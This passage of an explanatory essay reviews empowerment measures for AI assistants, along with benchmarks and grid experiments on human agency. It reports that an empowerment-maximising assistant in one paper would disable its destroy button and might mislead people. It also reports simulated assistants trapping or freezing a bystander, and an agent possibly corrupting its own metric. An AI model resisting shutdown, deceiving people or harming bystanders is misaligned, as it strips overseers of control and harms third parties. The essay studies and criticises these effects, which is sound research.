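*W* = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*)^ζ

where the sum is over all the possible goals. Setting ζ above 1 makes reliable goals count for more, and they suggest a value of 2. Someone who can be certain of either of two outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, and so has a one-in-two chance of reaching any of four outcomes, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

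The measure was tested in a small simulated grid where a locked door kept a person from most of the squares. The assistant did not know which square the person wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This approach replaces a guess about one goal with a list of possible goals, but someone still has to write the list. If every arrangement of the seven switches counts as a goal, the useless board is rated as valuable again. If the list is too short, the assistant may remove an option that somebody wanted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) suggests deriving the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. It also describes a compromise in which the assistant gives more weight to goals that its user seems to have. That would suit most AI agents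 better, because their users normally tell them the goal. When a tenant asks an agent to get their deposit back, the agent can favor that goal, but it needs to leave the tenant the choices that the instruction didn't cover, such as whether to threaten a lawsuit.

### When more options are worse

People can have too many options. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks the wrong item from a menu more often as the menu grows. If the person picks correctly 88 per cent of the time from two items, in this model they would do so 60 per cent of the time from six and 28 per cent from twenty. With ζ at 2, their power is 0.63 bits with two items, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. The assistant would therefore offer about six, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. But the tenant might reasonably prefer two options and an 88 per cent chance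 of getting the one they want, so even the improved measure can put too much value on variety.

The same approach gives an assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's delay-adjusted chance of getting what they wanted is 89 per cent. One confirmation raises this to 96 per cent, and a second lowers it slightly. However, the model treats people as equally careful every time, so it leaves out approval fatigue.

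Sometimes people want an option removed. Someone trying to stop gambling might ask an agent to block betting sites for a month. The block reduces what they can do during that month, but it may increase what they can do over ten years, because they keep their savings.

Every measure of this kind depends on a choice of time span. An agent that handles a tenant's dispute saves them an evening, while one that teaches them to handle it takes up the evening but may leave them more capable next year. Heitzig and Potham include separate settings for how soon people reach their goals and how much weight the assistant gives to their later power. The mathematics doesn't determine these settings, and a provider that picked a short span could describe an agent that made its users dependent as one that empowered them.

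A long time span causes a different problem, because an assistant that expects to be useful for years has a reason to keep itself running. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it would disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. It would usually leave the pause button working, unless it thought people would press it too often or lose too much while it was paused. The paper also says that such an assistant might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach more goals.

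Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they happen only when they increase total human power as the assistant measures it. The effects are serious faults for the person using the assistant. People most need to switch off an assistant when it misjudges how useful it is, and the same misjudgment would lead it to disable its off switch. Heitzig and Potham do not recommend fully maximising the measure, because it probably misses important aspects of power, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

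Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by people's beliefs and values instead of their options. By this standard, an assistant that gave someone many options but lied about them would still disempower them. They argue that even a well-intentioned AI system risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs. Their standard fits ordinary ideas of agency better than counting outcomes does, but it is much harder to calculate and therefore harder to use in training.

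### Testing how assistants treat their users

Developers can also test for particular behaviours without reducing power to one formula. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated requests covering six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

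A language model scored each response, starting from 10 points and deducting for faults. In one test, a simulated student asked for help understanding a statistical result without being told the answer. A model that asked what the statistic measured and suggested a small experiment scored 10, while one that explained the answer outright scored 0. In the test of value manipulation, the simulated user held an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicted with a conventional one, such as money. Models lost points for steering the user back towards the conventional value.

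Support for human agency was low to moderate and varied widely between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better, so developers can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

The scores depend on contestable views about what agency requires. A model gains points for declining to make an important decision even when the user explicitly asks it to, but choosing to rely on someone else's judgment can be a way of exercising agency. Experienced users may also prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge these disagreements and warn against treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise. The benchmark also tests single replies from chat assistants, so it doesn't show whether an agent would stay within its mandate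 during a three-week task.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that providers could run on records of real use. It compares how often people get the outcome they were pursuing with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose users of an agent have eight equally common goals, each result satisfies exactly one, and users get the right one 80 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. By their formula, the results carry at least 1.7 of a possible 3 bits of information about what users wanted.

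A provider could draw the wrong conclusion from the bits alone, because an agent that reliably gave people the wrong thing would also reveal something about their goals. The provider therefore also has to look at the success rate, which requires knowing what each user wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the check for monitoring but not for training, since an agent rewarded for its score may learn to corrupt the measurement.

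### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that empowers its user can still take power away from someone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants in simulated grids that contained a user and a bystander. The user and bystander could reach their goals without competing, and could even occupy the same goal square. The assistant's only aim was to increase the user's power, which the researchers measured in four ways.

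In one grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where it trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it learned to do this increasingly often during training. Nobody had told it to harm the bystander, but the bystander's movements sometimes limited the user's, so freezing the bystander increased the user's power.

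Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the goals in the hallway grid, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary homes or offices, because the researchers had designed the layout around a narrow passage. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that found the effect in a lower but still important share of automatically generated environments, 27 to 56 per cent.

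AI agents could do something similar wherever people share a limited resource. If an agent books every viewing of a flat so that its user can choose a time later, it gives the user more options by taking them from other flat-hunters, even though the user may never have wanted to shut anyone out.

One possible fix is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost power, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their goals significantly less often than with an assistant that considered only the user. The method would also be hard to extend to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

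A sum can still hide a large loss. Suppose a user's power rises from 1 bit to 4 while a bystander's falls from 2 to 0. The total rises from 3 to 4, so the assistant would approve. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the power *W* of different people in a way that gives more weight to those who have little:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*W*)

The sum includes everyone affected, and a larger ξ gives the least powerful more protection. With ξ at 1, *P* falls from about 0.4 to −0.1 in this example, so the assistant would refuse.

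That setting stops an assistant from taking away one person's last choice to benefit one other person, but not to benefit several. If three people have 1 bit each, an assistant could raise *P* by taking away one person's only bit in exchange for raising the other two to 3 bits. A ξ of about 10 would rule out such a trade for up to a thousand beneficiaries, but the assistant would then also reject some changes that helped hundreds of people a great deal and took away a choice that one person barely valued.

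Neither repair accounts for who is entitled to what. If the tenant wins back the $1,200, the landlord has less money and can do less. An assistant that added up both people's power would count this as a loss, even though the landlord had no right to keep the money. An assistant that favoured the less powerful person would tend to side with a poor tenant even if the tenant had wrecked the flat. An agent needs rules about what its user may take from others if it is to press a justified claim firmly and also leave a hallway clear. Those rules have to come from law and morality, because counting people's options doesn't supply them.
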